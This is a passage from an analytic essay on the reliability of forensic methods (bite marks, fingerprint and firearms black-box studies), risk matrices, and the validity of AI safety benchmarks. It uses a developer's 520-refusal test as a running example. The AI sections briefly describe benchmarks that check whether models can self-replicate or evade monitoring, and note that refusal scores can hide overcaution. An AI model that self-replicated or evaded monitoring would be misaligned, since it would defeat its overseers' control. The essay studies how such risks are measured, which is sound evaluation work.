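When defendants challenged bite-mark evidence, many judges relied on earlier rulings instead of examining studies. Beecher-Monas gives several examples. In 1993, the Arkansas Supreme Court approved testimony by West, the dentist in Duncan's case, because bite-mark evidence was "widely accepted by the courts". In 1999, New Jersey's highest court noted that 30 states had admitted it, and a Michigan appeal court counted 35. In 2002, Indiana's supreme court noted that the defendant had not argued that the method had become less reliable since the state first admitted it in 1977, but that reasoning assumes someone had shown it to be reliable then.

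Gordon (2026), in *Old habits die hard*, uses psychology to explain this deference, partly as an information cascade, in which people who decide one after another copy earlier decisions and disregard their own evidence. If most of the judges in 35 rulings merely followed the others, the rulings contain little more information than the first one, even though they look like 35 separate assessments. For bite marks, the first ruling was *Marx*, a case with an unusually clear mark and unusual teeth.

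Gordon also points to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing. A judge may feel more responsible if a murderer goes free after she excludes bite mark evidence than if an innocent person goes to prison after she admits it as usual. The rulings fit this account, but they would look much the same if judges believed that the law required them to follow precedent, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations by studying rulings alone.

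A recent New Jersey case shows that precedent need not have this effect. French Lee was convicted of two burglaries of a pizza shop, and the only evidence linking him to them was a fingerprint comparison. Prosecutors pointed out that courts had accepted such comparisons for more than 100 years. *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, by Pease, Strauss and Goff, explains that in June 2026 the state's supreme court ordered a hearing on their reliability. The court had decided three years earlier that courts should reconsider a method they had approved under *Frye* when the science behind it had changed. Lawyers can treat earlier rulings on the law as binding and still accept that new experiments may change the facts.

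Gordon has since studied Canadian courts, where she found similar confidence in familiar methods. CityNews' *Evidence courts rely on in crime investigation may not be as accurate* (2026) reports that courts treat bloodstain pattern analysis as solid proof. In one study, however, analysts correctly classified only 70% of patterns on solid surfaces and 62% on fabric.

Appeal courts seldom correct a trial judge who admits a method because other judges do, since *Joiner* requires them to defer to the trial judge. Giannelli quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, who said that a busy trial judge could rely on decades of case law to refuse a hearing and expect the appeal court to accept the refusal. When most trial judges admit a method, deference mostly keeps it in use. The 2009 committee found that appeal courts second-guessed trial judges more readily in civil cases than in criminal ones,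 so the standard of review is only part of the explanation.

### Lawyers who do not object

A judge rarely examines a method unless a lawyer objects to it. The best figures on objections come from psychology. Neal, Slobogin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, collected 22 surveys in which experienced forensic mental health practitioners named the assessment tools they used in legal cases. The practitioners named 364 tools, such as tests of a defendant's mental state or risk of reoffending.

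Researchers had tested about 90% of these tools in some way. Neal and colleagues could clearly identify about 67% as generally accepted, but only about 40% had generally favourable reviews of their technical quality in authorities such as the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*. General acceptance was only weakly related to those reviews, so a judge would learn little about a tool's quality from its acceptance.

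Neal and colleagues then examined 372 court cases involving 30 of the tools. Lawyers challenged the evidence in 19 cases (5.1%) and succeeded in six. They hardly ever challenged the most scientifically suspect tools. *Study Finds Courts Failing to Filter out 'Junk Science'* (2020), from SADO, a Michigan public defenders' office, describes why most challenges failed. Trial judges often treated the objection as a question of how much weight the jury should give the evidence, the same mistake that prompted the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, and appeal courts deferred to trial judges.

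The 40% counts each tool once, however often it is used, so it does not measure how often a poorly reviewed test reaches a courtroom. The 67% covers only about half of the tools, those for which Neal and colleagues found enough data to judge general acceptance. The court cases do not show what happened in disputes that ended in a plea bargain or a settlement. The success rate is based on only 19 challenges, so even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

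A missing objection does not always mean that a lawyer failed, since some tools are sound and some evidence hardly matters to the outcome. Failing to object to bite-mark evidence is harder to excuse. Beecher-Monas found that most bite-mark testimony entered trials unchallenged, and she cites the law professor Keith Findley's view that defence lawyers as a group are poorly prepared to contest scientific evidence. Money probably explains part of the difference between criminal and civil cases. A drug company facing thousands of similar claims can spend heavily on a challenge that helps it in all of them, while a poor criminal defendant may have a lawyer with no budget for an expert.

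### Practitioners who judge their own method

Under both *Frye* and *Daubert*, judges ask what the relevant scientific community thinks. For bite marks, they have often treated the dentists who do the comparisons as that community. In *Hill*, a 2023 case which involved a man convicted partly on a bite mark, the federal appeal judges cited the American Board of Forensic Odontology's guidelines at length, and even the dissent treated the board as the relevant scientific community. Morgan objects that forensic dentists run the board and that many of them have an interest in continuing the work. The judges in *Frye*, by contrast, looked to physiologists and psychologists, not only to the inventor of the lie detector test.

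For example, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences referred NIST's review to its own dental section, which wrote a reply with two other dental organisations whose leaders largely overlapped. The practitioners agreed that the accuracy of bite marks on skin was uncertain and that examiners' interpretations varied substantially. But they blamed the variation on poor research methods and insisted that bite marks could still rule people out. They also said that good research was hard because ethics boards would not approve studies in which volunteers were bitten.

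Some practitioners treated Bush's experiments as an attack. She recalls that forensic dentists praised her work until defence lawyers began to cite it, and that the dentists then bullied and verbally attacked her and her colleagues. Open Casebook's *The Persistent Past* describes a campaign by bite-mark analysts to discredit her and her husband, who worked with her.

Self-interest may not be the only reason bite mark evidence stays in use. Bite marks often appear in cases of sexual assault or violence against children, and Morgan suggests that horror at these crimes makes it harder for examiners, and perhaps judges, to give up evidence against a suspect. Practitioners can also change their minds, though juries had relied on West's testimony for years before he did. According to Reason's *Will This Mississippi Man on Death Row Get a Chance To Prove* (2026), he later said in another case that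 he did not think the method was reliable enough for court.

### Late feedback and the cost of reopening cases

A dentist who matches a bite mark to the wrong person may never learn of the mistake, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. A guilty verdict will even look like confirmation of the match. Beecher-Monas found that bite mark identification had no blind, external proficiency tests with realistic material, which could have shown dentists their errors.

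Most known errors were discovered through DNA testing, often long after the trial. In Mississippi, Kennedy Brewer was sentenced to death after bite-mark testimony. He left prison in 2007, but the state did not clear him until 2008, after a DNA database led investigators to another man, who confessed. If nobody has kept biological material that a laboratory can test, an error can remain hidden indefinitely, so the number of known wrongful convictions is a minimum.

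Correcting a known error can threaten many other verdicts. The judges in *Hill* said so when they refused to overturn the conviction, writing that if they accepted the defendant's argument, "most convictions involving forensic evidence would never be final". This concern has some merit, because witnesses die, memories fade, and a court cannot easily hold a fair new trial after 40 years. But the longer judges keep admitting the method, the more convictions courts may have to reopen.

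The US Supreme Court has long held that prosecutors violate a defendant's rights if they knowingly use false evidence. It has never extended this rule to evidence that seemed sound at trial but was later discredited, and it declined to hear McCrory's case in 2024. People convicted on such evidence therefore depend heavily on state law. Davis Vanguard's *States Take Uneven Approach to Convictions Built on 'Junk Science'* (2026) reports that Texas passed the first law on these convictions in 2013 and that six other states have followed. In the 13 years since, nobody facing execution in Texas has won relief under the law. Hawaii's supreme court took a more generous approach in July 2026, holding that courts should judge a conviction based on later-discredited science by the same standard as one based on knowingly false evidence.

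Prosecutors can also defend a verdict after the science behind it has been discredited. The Intercept (2024) reports that prosecutors in McCrory's case began calling the bite mark "teeth marks" and argued that jurors could have compared the marks with a mould of his teeth without an expert. Alabama's courts accepted this argument, but Huffaker rejected it, reasoning that jurors should not consider a comparison too unreliable for an expert to make. Alabama asked Huffaker to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison at the end of October 2026.

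### The lack of a replacement

People may also keep a poor method because they have nothing better. DNA analysis has partly replaced bite-mark comparison, since many laboratories now use a suspected bite only to decide where to look for saliva. But DNA analysis works only if the attacker's DNA is there and someone collects it properly. Even then, it may not show how the DNA got there, which matters if the suspect lived with the victim.

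In the *Hedges* case, the prosecution wanted to show which of two adults had bitten the boy, and the dentist's evidence addressed that question directly. In McCrory's case, the judge described the rest of the evidence as thin. Without the bite mark, the prosecution's argument would have had a gap in both cases. These cases only suggest that the lack of an alternative affects what courts admit, because none of the studies described here measured that effect.

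### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that engineers, project managers and safety officers use to decide which hazards to deal with first. One side shows how likely an event is, the other shows how severe it would be, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can rank hazards in the wrong order.

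To illustrate the problem, suppose a company's risk matrix calls a hazard likely if its yearly probability is above 50%, and severe if it would cost more than £500,000. Hazards that are both likely and severe are rated high, those that are neither are rated low, and the rest are rated medium. We can check these ratings against the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost.

| Hazard | Probability | Cost | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
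|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £350,000 | Low | £140,000 |
| B | 30% | £450,000 | Low | £135,000 |
| C | 60% | £150,000 | Medium | £90,000 |
| D | 10% | £650,000 | Medium | £65,000 |

The company would deal with C and D first, although A and B have larger expected losses. The same error occurs whenever each hazard's probability, *p*, and its cost in millions of pounds, *c*, add up to 0.75, so that costlier events are less likely. A hazard then gets a low rating only if both *p* and *c* are between 0.25 and 0.5, which makes its expected loss, *p* × *c*, at least 0.125. Every medium hazard has an expected loss below 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium hazard wrong, and choosing between them at random would be more accurate.

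Cox called risk matrices "worse than useless" when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a realistic condition because minor accidents are usually more common than disasters. He also found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs receive the same rating even when one risk is far larger than the other.

Defenders reply that Cox judged matrices by a task they were not designed for. A company that knew the exact probabilities and costs could calculate its expected losses without a matrix. Most users have only rough estimates, and they use the grid to start a discussion, record their judgements and pick out hazards for closer study. *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (Nijs Jan Duijm, 2015) accepts many of the criticisms but argues that better scales and careful design could reduce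 the problems. Cox recommended caution and a clear explanation of the judgements behind each rating, rather than a ban.

This is a fair defence of using a matrix to aid discussion, but not of using one to decide which hazards get money. A matrix can reverse the order of two risks even when its inputs are exact, so having only rough inputs does not excuse the error. Yet matrices remain common. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, uses one to classify hazards, and the international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, includes them among its methods. They are cheap, easy to explain and familiar to the people who approve safety budgets, while a full quantitative analysis needs data and specialists that many organisations lack. Companies also get little feedback on their rankings, and one that ranks a rare disaster too low may not find out for decades.

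### Which causes need a courtroom

Binding precedent, deference on appeal and the finality of convictions all depend on courts. Engineers keep using risk matrices without a court requiring it, and employers can screen staff by polygraph without a judge's approval, so changing the rules of evidence would not affect either practice.

Outside court, habit can keep a method in use much as precedent does in court, because a team that used a test last year will find it easier to use again than to justify replacing. Practitioners can judge their own method in any organisation, and poor feedback and the lack of an affordable replacement are at least as common in safety work as in criminal trials. The lack of objections is a more serious problem outside court. A defence lawyer may fail to challenge bite mark evidence, but doing so is at least part of the job, whereas a developer reviewing its 520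 refusals may have nobody present whose job is to challenge that evidence.

Unlike a court, the developer can drop a bad test without retrying anyone, although it should then re-examine the models it released because they passed the test.

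## Stating what a test result is meant to show

Screening an AI evaluation starts with writing down the claim its result is meant to support. The developer with the 520 refusals has concluded that its model is "safe to release", but has not said who will use the model or how much harm would prove the conclusion wrong, so no experiment can yet count against it.

### Validity depends on the claim

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of what people infer from a score and what they do with it, not of the test itself. Michael Kane later built a method on this idea. On their view, the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Suppose the developer reruns the 520 requests after every update to catch changes that accidentally break the model's refusals. The list may do this well, since a sudden fall from 520 refusals to 400 would show that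 something had gone wrong. But it may be useless for predicting whether criminals will get help from the released product.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) compare Messick's view with a rival account in which validity belongs to the instrument. On that account, a thermometer is valid because heat causes its reading to rise. They consider the two accounts compatible, since the rival account concerns how a measurement relates to the world and Messick's concerns how people justify a conclusion. Messick's view is more practical for screening, because decision-makers have to approve a particular use and developers rarely know exactly what causes a model to refuse.

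Few benchmarks come with a clear statement of what they are for. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, gives one for 18 test items that check whether models can tell which text to obey, for instance when a document quotes a command. The results are meant to help diagnose faults in test items, scoring rules and particular models, and Reynolds explicitly rules out using them to certify a model for release or to rank vendors.

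### From 520 answers to a release

The developer's argument has four stages, each making a larger claim than the one before:

1. **These answers.** The model refused 520 requests on the day of the test.
2. **This kind of task.** It would refuse nearly all other requests of the same kind.
3. **This property.** It has a stable tendency to withhold help with harmful activities.
4. **This deployment.** People who use the released product will not get useful help with crime.

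Statisticians understand the step from the first stage to the second best. Score each reply 1 if the model helps and 0 if it refuses. The average score over the *n* requests is the empirical error:

R̂ = (1/*n*) × (sum of the scores) = 0/520 = 0

The developer wants to know the expected error, *R*, which is the average over every request of that kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating R̂ as an estimate of *R*. The model must be independent of the test data, so its training must not have included the list. The requests must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough requests. Researchers can sometimes relax these conditions, but the developer has a basic problem with the second one because its staff wrote the 520 requests, and it is unclear what population they represent.

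Inferring a property of the model from its results is harder. As Reynolds points out, a benchmark that records only "refused" or "answered" cannot show whether a model was safe, overcautious, incapable or confused. Suppose one model refuses because it recognises harmful aims, while another refuses any request containing words like "poison". Both would refuse all 520 blunt requests, but only the first would refuse a polite, harmful request that avoids such words.

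Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain why a longer list of the same sort would not help. Let *o* be what the team observes and *z* the hidden property behind it. Any proposed explanation can be written as:

p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)

More data of the same kind improve the estimate of p(*o*), the pattern of observations, but don't help estimate q(*z* | *o*), which links those observations to the hidden property. To tell the two models apart, the team needs different evidence, such as harmful requests in mild language and harmless requests that mention poison.

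The last step, to deployment, depends on people and products as well as the model. Users may keep trying for an hour, write in another language, or connect the model to other software.

### A claim that could be false

Ulurmak and Kurban advise benchmark authors to state the intended interpretation, the population, the procedure and the decision before they treat a difference in scores as evidence. Following this advice, the developer could replace "safe to release" with a claim like this:

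> In the first three months after release, the chatbot, with its content filter on, will give usable help in fewer than 1 in 100 English conversations where an adult without specialist training spends up to an hour seeking help with phishing, poisoning or identity theft.

The developer would also need a rule for what counts as "usable". For example, two fraud investigators or toxicologists might each have to judge independently that a reply would save the person real effort. The claim could then turn out to be false, and the developer could check it by paying people to attempt these tasks before release and reviewing a sample of real conversations afterwards.

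Between the 520 refusals and this claim lie at least seven assumptions:

- Nobody trained the model on the 520 requests or close copies of them.
- The requests resemble what such users would actually type.
- A model that refuses a first request will usually keep refusing for an hour.
- The model responds to the harmful aim, not just to alarming words.
- The scoring counts a reply as a refusal only if it gives no usable help, with no faulty answer key or script.
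- Customers will get the same model, instructions and filter that the team tested.
- Users will not learn a trick during the three months that the team never tried.

The developer can check the sixth assumption in an afternoon, but the third and seventh need new experiments, and no test before release can fully establish the seventh.

Even if the claim is true, it is not enough to justify releasing the model. Someone has to weigh harm against benefit and decide whether a rate just below 1 in 100 is acceptable. The developer also needs separate claims about dangers this one does not cover, such as attacks on computer networks.

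### Coverage

To judge whether a score supports a claim, researchers check whether the test covers the property it is meant to measure, and whether its scores correlate with related measures, do not correlate with unrelated ones, and predict later behaviour.

A test has good coverage if its questions sample the whole property, not just the part that is easiest to score. The coverage figures for 194,955 benchmark questions in *Measurement Without Validity* come from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which compared benchmarks with the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;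 loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Prandi and colleagues read the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks the developers used. They selected five of these benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. A language model then sorted every question by the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies in the code. The finding that no question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research comes from this sorting.

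*Measurement Without Validity* overstates this finding by describing it as zero coverage across the entire public benchmark corpus. Prandi and colleagues studied six benchmarks, and one of them, a general knowledge test called MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions. They left out coding tests as less relevant to safety, although programming skill surely matters for automated AI research. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from outside organisations.

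The sorting was also imperfect. On the 597 questions that human experts labelled, the language model found about three-quarters of the experts' capability labels. But if hardly any of those questions concerned loss of control, the check could not show whether the model would recognise one that did.

Still, sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because these six benchmarks mostly contain exam questions and short puzzles. The larger counts also overstate coverage. The study counts 844 questions as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of these concern whether a model's values match human intentions, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88% coverage, mainly because the study treats any factual question a model might get wrong as a test of its tendency to make things up. Only 642 questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion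 or deception.

Later work has started to fill the gap. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembles 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and groups them by the code's four risks, including loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether models can perform the parts of self-replication, such as finding their own files, copying them to another computer and running them there. It also tests whether models can evade monitoring.

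*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) distinguishes whether a benchmark exists from whether it supports a claim about deployment. For example, if self-replication takes five independent steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it will complete all five only about 33% of the time. Its average score of 80% would make it look much more capable of replicating than it is. An agent that can retry failed steps, though, may do better than 33%.

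### Agreement with related measures

A developer could compare how models rank on its 520 requests with how they rank on other refusal benchmarks, since tests of the same property should rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses rank correlation for this comparison, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

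Benchmarks for the same capability consistently correlated with each other. Those labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often did not, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model may therefore score well on one refusal benchmark and poorly on another.

Two refusal benchmarks can give different answers even if both are good, because one might test blunt requests and the other long conversations. But a developer cannot claim to have measured "refusal" in general if the answer depends on which benchmark it happened to choose.

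### Independence from general capability

A safety score should also differ from measures of things other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and other skills. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark.

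| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists human-written attacks on its safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
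| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training.

The choice of formula alone can determine what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for another measure, root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

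A high correlation with capability rules out some claims but not others. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, a developer can still use TruthfulQA to argue that its new model repeats fewer. It cannot use the score to argue that its safety team caused the improvement, since a larger model might have scored just as well without that team. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues note, because a test that produced random numbers would also have one. The −0.31 correlation for human-written attacks is also hard to distinguish from zero because it is based on only 26 models.

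Later studies support a mixed picture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that refusal and bias benchmarks often agree with each other less well than capability benchmarks do. If they mostly measured general capability, they would agree about as well, so this finding fits the low correlations that Ren and colleagues found for bias and attacks on safeguards. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that four agent-safety benchmarks also agreed poorly when checked on 12 models. The models in the 2024 study are now old, so a developer that relies on a safety benchmark should recalculate the correlation with current ones.

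### Prediction of later behaviour

The most direct evidence for a claim about deployment is that earlier scores predicted what happened in use. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Bean and others, published in 2026, in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone. But people who used the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources, and the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Some users left out important details or ignored good advice, and some models misread what users told them.

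A hospital that relied on the models' own scores would have expected the opposite result. The same gap could help the developer if criminals also use its model clumsily, but the developer cannot assume they will.

Evaluators often replace real users with simulated ones to save money. *Measurement Without Validity* reports a study in which shopping assistants' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Before using simulated fraudsters to support its claim, the developer should compare them with some real people attempting the same tasks.

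### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions set out this reasoning in a document they call a validity case. It states the claim behind a decision, explains why the observations support it, and names what could undermine it. It also says why the evidence applies to the people and setting in question, how far anyone may rely on the result, who must answer a challenge, and what changes would require a new assessment. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

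- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the result.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the result for that use only, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its use and reconsider past decisions.

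This approach was designed for decisions about people. In the main example, an employer plans to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts that they will leave within a year, and managers take a low score to mean that an applicant lacks diligence. The model predicted well for past employees, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and nobody had tested the model on the kind of applicants the company used to turn away. The assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence and not allow automatic rejection without further evidence.

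In the running example, the claim "safe to release" would get the first finding, and the narrower claim about three months of conversations would get the second. If paid testers then tried for an hour each and rarely succeeded, the developer might get the third finding for an English chatbot with its filter on, but not for a version that can browse the web.

A validity case is better than a single safety score because a strong result on one question cannot hide a serious weakness on another. However, Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that using a validity case improves decisions, or that different assessors would reach the same finding. A developer could answer every question and still have a poor argument.

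### Measuring construct validity with statistics

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to measure construct validity. It starts from the latent factor models that social scientists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, and the scaling laws that computer scientists use to predict performance from a model's size.

Kearns argues that both confuse ability with size. If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of reading, arithmetic and running, their scores would rise together, and a factor analysis might produce a "general ability" that was mostly age. Size plays a similar role among language models. This also matters for the safetywashing study, because its capability score correlated closely with the computing power used in training.

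Kearns's structured capabilities model separates an AI model's size from its abilities. It uses size to help predict abilities, and abilities to predict scores, while allowing for measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it described the data more simply than the latent factor model did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

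Factor analysis is a promising way to find out how many abilities underlie a set of scores, much as Stewart and colleagues did for refusals in HarmBench. But researchers cannot determine from the statistics what to call those abilities. If every refusal benchmark used the same alarming words, a model that merely avoided those words would score well on all of them, and the analysis would find one factor that someone might label "safety".

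### Whether safety can be defined in advance

Critics can object that this procedure requires a definition nobody can give. Some people take "AI safety" to include bias and misinformation, while others use the term mainly for catastrophic risks. Ren and colleagues call the field "poorly defined". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found weaknesses in how researchers define and test what they want to measure. If experts cannot agree on the construct, asking a developer to state it may only produce an arbitrary definition.

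People can test a narrow claim even if they disagree about what a broad term like "safety" means. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors can test it against a clinical definition of the disease without agreeing on what health is. Likewise, people who disagree about whether safety includes political bias can agree on whether a chatbot gave someone a working phishing email.

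A developer can narrow a claim further by making it comparative, for example by saying only that its new model gives less help with fraud than the one it already sells. *When No Benchmark Exists* reports that when language models grade answers, the absolute scores shift between graders and between runs, while comparisons between the tested models are more stable. However, a favorable comparison doesn't show that the new model is safe, because the older one may be dangerous.

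A developer that sees its results first can cheat by narrowing the claim until the results support it, so it should write the claim down before running the test. Even with narrow claims, people can still disagree about which ones a release requires. That disagreement is partly political and no benchmark can settle it, but it is easier to discuss when the developer's list of claims is public. For example, if the list omits loss of control, critics can point out the omission.

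## Testing the method on cases with known answers

Once the developer has written down its claim, it can test whether the 520 requests can support it. The most direct test is a validation study, in which researchers hide the known answers from whoever applies the method and count how often it is right. Forensic scientists learned to run these studies partly by making mistakes, and AI evaluators can learn a good deal from their experience.

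### Black-box studies

Examiners compare fingerprints or bullets subjectively, so PCAST recommended treating the examiner as a black box and judging only the answers. In a black-box study, many examiners each receive a series of problems, such as a smudged print and a clean print from a known finger, and answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive" for each one. The researchers know which pairs match, so they can count the errors.

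PCAST did not accept long experience as a substitute for such tests, because examiners rarely learn whether their conclusions in real cases were right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases. The FBI had made about 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake, so his figure was correct only if every mistake had been discovered.

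PCAST also set conditions for a good study. The samples should be as poor as those in real cases and numerous enough to estimate an error rate. Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. The researchers should fix their design and analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data. Separate groups should then reach similar results.

Older firearms studies show how a test with known answers can overstate accuracy. In four of them, examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to a small set of guns, and the right gun was always in the set. An examiner could get a perfect score by choosing the closest match each time. The examiners gave 10,230 answers and got two wrong. In studies where the right gun could be missing, false positives were roughly 100 times as common. The director of a US military forensic laboratory compared such designs to a Sudoku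 puzzle, in which each answer helps with the next. A multiple-choice test for AI models has a similar weakness if "none of the above" is never correct.

Prosecutors and forensic organisations attacked the report. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) collects their objections. The National District Attorneys Association called the report "scientifically irresponsible", the FBI said it ignored many published studies, and an association of crime laboratory directors found its definition of a rigorous study arbitrary. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum. It had asked its critics for the missing studies and examined more than 400 papers they cited, but the Justice Department eventually said it had nothing to add. Several critics thought a subjective method could be validated without testing it on cases with known answers, but none explained how.

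The developer of a program that interprets DNA mixtures objected that nobody needed to test it, because its mathematics made it impossible to implicate the wrong person. PCAST accepted that the mathematics was sound, but pointed out that the program also relied on assumptions about DNA profiles, and that only experiments could check those assumptions. In a New York murder case, his program and a rival program had reached different conclusions about the same sample.

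Fingerprint specialists raised a better objection, that black-box studies might use up the money for research into objective methods. PCAST agreed that once a subjective method had passed its tests, such research was a better investment than more black-box studies. Examiners who wanted to testify using an untested method had to test it first, but PCAST thought it would often make more sense to stop testifying and develop an objective method instead.

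### One fingerprint study and one firearms study

The FBI Laboratory and its collaborators published the best-known fingerprint study in 2011. They assembled 520 matching pairs of prints and 224 non-matching pairs. They searched a database of 58 million prints for lookalikes to make the non-matching pairs difficult. Each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs. The examiners made six false identifications among 3,628 conclusive answers about non-matching pairs, a rate of about 1 in 600. Allowing for chance, PCAST thought the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306.

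PCAST praised this study, although the FBI's obvious stake in fingerprints fits poorly with PCAST's condition about independence. A study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher error rate, with 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive answers, or about 1 in 24. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. Without them, the rate would fall to 0.7%, but PCAST would not discard errors after the fact, which seems right because a clerical error in a real case can also send someone to prison.

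The FBI group also checked consistency by giving 72 of the examiners some of the same fingerprint pairs about seven months later (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. When they changed their minds, they mostly switched to "inconclusive".

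For firearms, PCAST found only one well-designed study, completed in 2014 by the US government's Ames Laboratory. The researchers fired cartridges from 25 new pistols and sent 218 examiners 15 problems each. In each problem, the examiner compared one cartridge case with three from a known gun. The examiners did not know that five of the 15 matched and ten did not. In 2,178 non-matching comparisons, they correctly excluded the gun 1,421 times, gave 735 inconclusive answers and made 22 false identifications.

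Five examiners made 20 of those 22 errors, so the average error rate is a poor guide to any one examiner's rate. PCAST concluded that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because a single study could not show that its result was reproducible.

### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

The Ames examiners gave an inconclusive answer in about a third of the non-matching comparisons, and researchers disagree about how to count these. Suppose examiners judge 1,000 non-matching pairs. They correctly exclude 650, wrongly identify 10 and call 340 inconclusive. The error rate depends on the rule:

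| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 10 / 660 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |

These figures are invented, but the Ames results give almost exactly the same three rates. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes a later FBI study in which the gap was even wider. In 2,842 comparisons of non-matching bullets, examiners made 20 false identifications and gave 1,861 inconclusive answers. The three rules give error rates of 0.7%, 2.0% and 66%.

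Monson and colleagues do not count inconclusive answers as errors. A bullet may hit a wall, or dirt may keep the barrel from marking it clearly. An examiner without enough information should say so rather than guess. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer cannot be false, and having that option gives examiners an alternative to a bad identification. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* adds a formal argument that "inconclusive" can be defined as precisely as the other two answers.

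PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out when calculating error rates, since prosecutors mostly use conclusive ones against a defendant. In its example, a method produces 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Counting the inconclusive answers gives an error rate of 1%, even though every conclusive answer was wrong.

Other critics would count at least some inconclusive answers as errors, because examiners in a study can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" on hard problems. Albright (2022) argues in *How to make better forensic decisions* that this option hides how examiners perform on difficult items and makes them look better on the rest.

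There is some evidence that forensic examiners answer differently when they recognise a test. The crime laboratory in Houston slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work, and the examiners sometimes recognise them. According to Undark (2026), an analysis published in 2025 found that when they did, they gave fewer definite answers and more inconclusive ones. But the journal that published the analysis is investigating it after complaints, and one critic called its comparison of a single laboratory's tests with national studies "apples to oranges".

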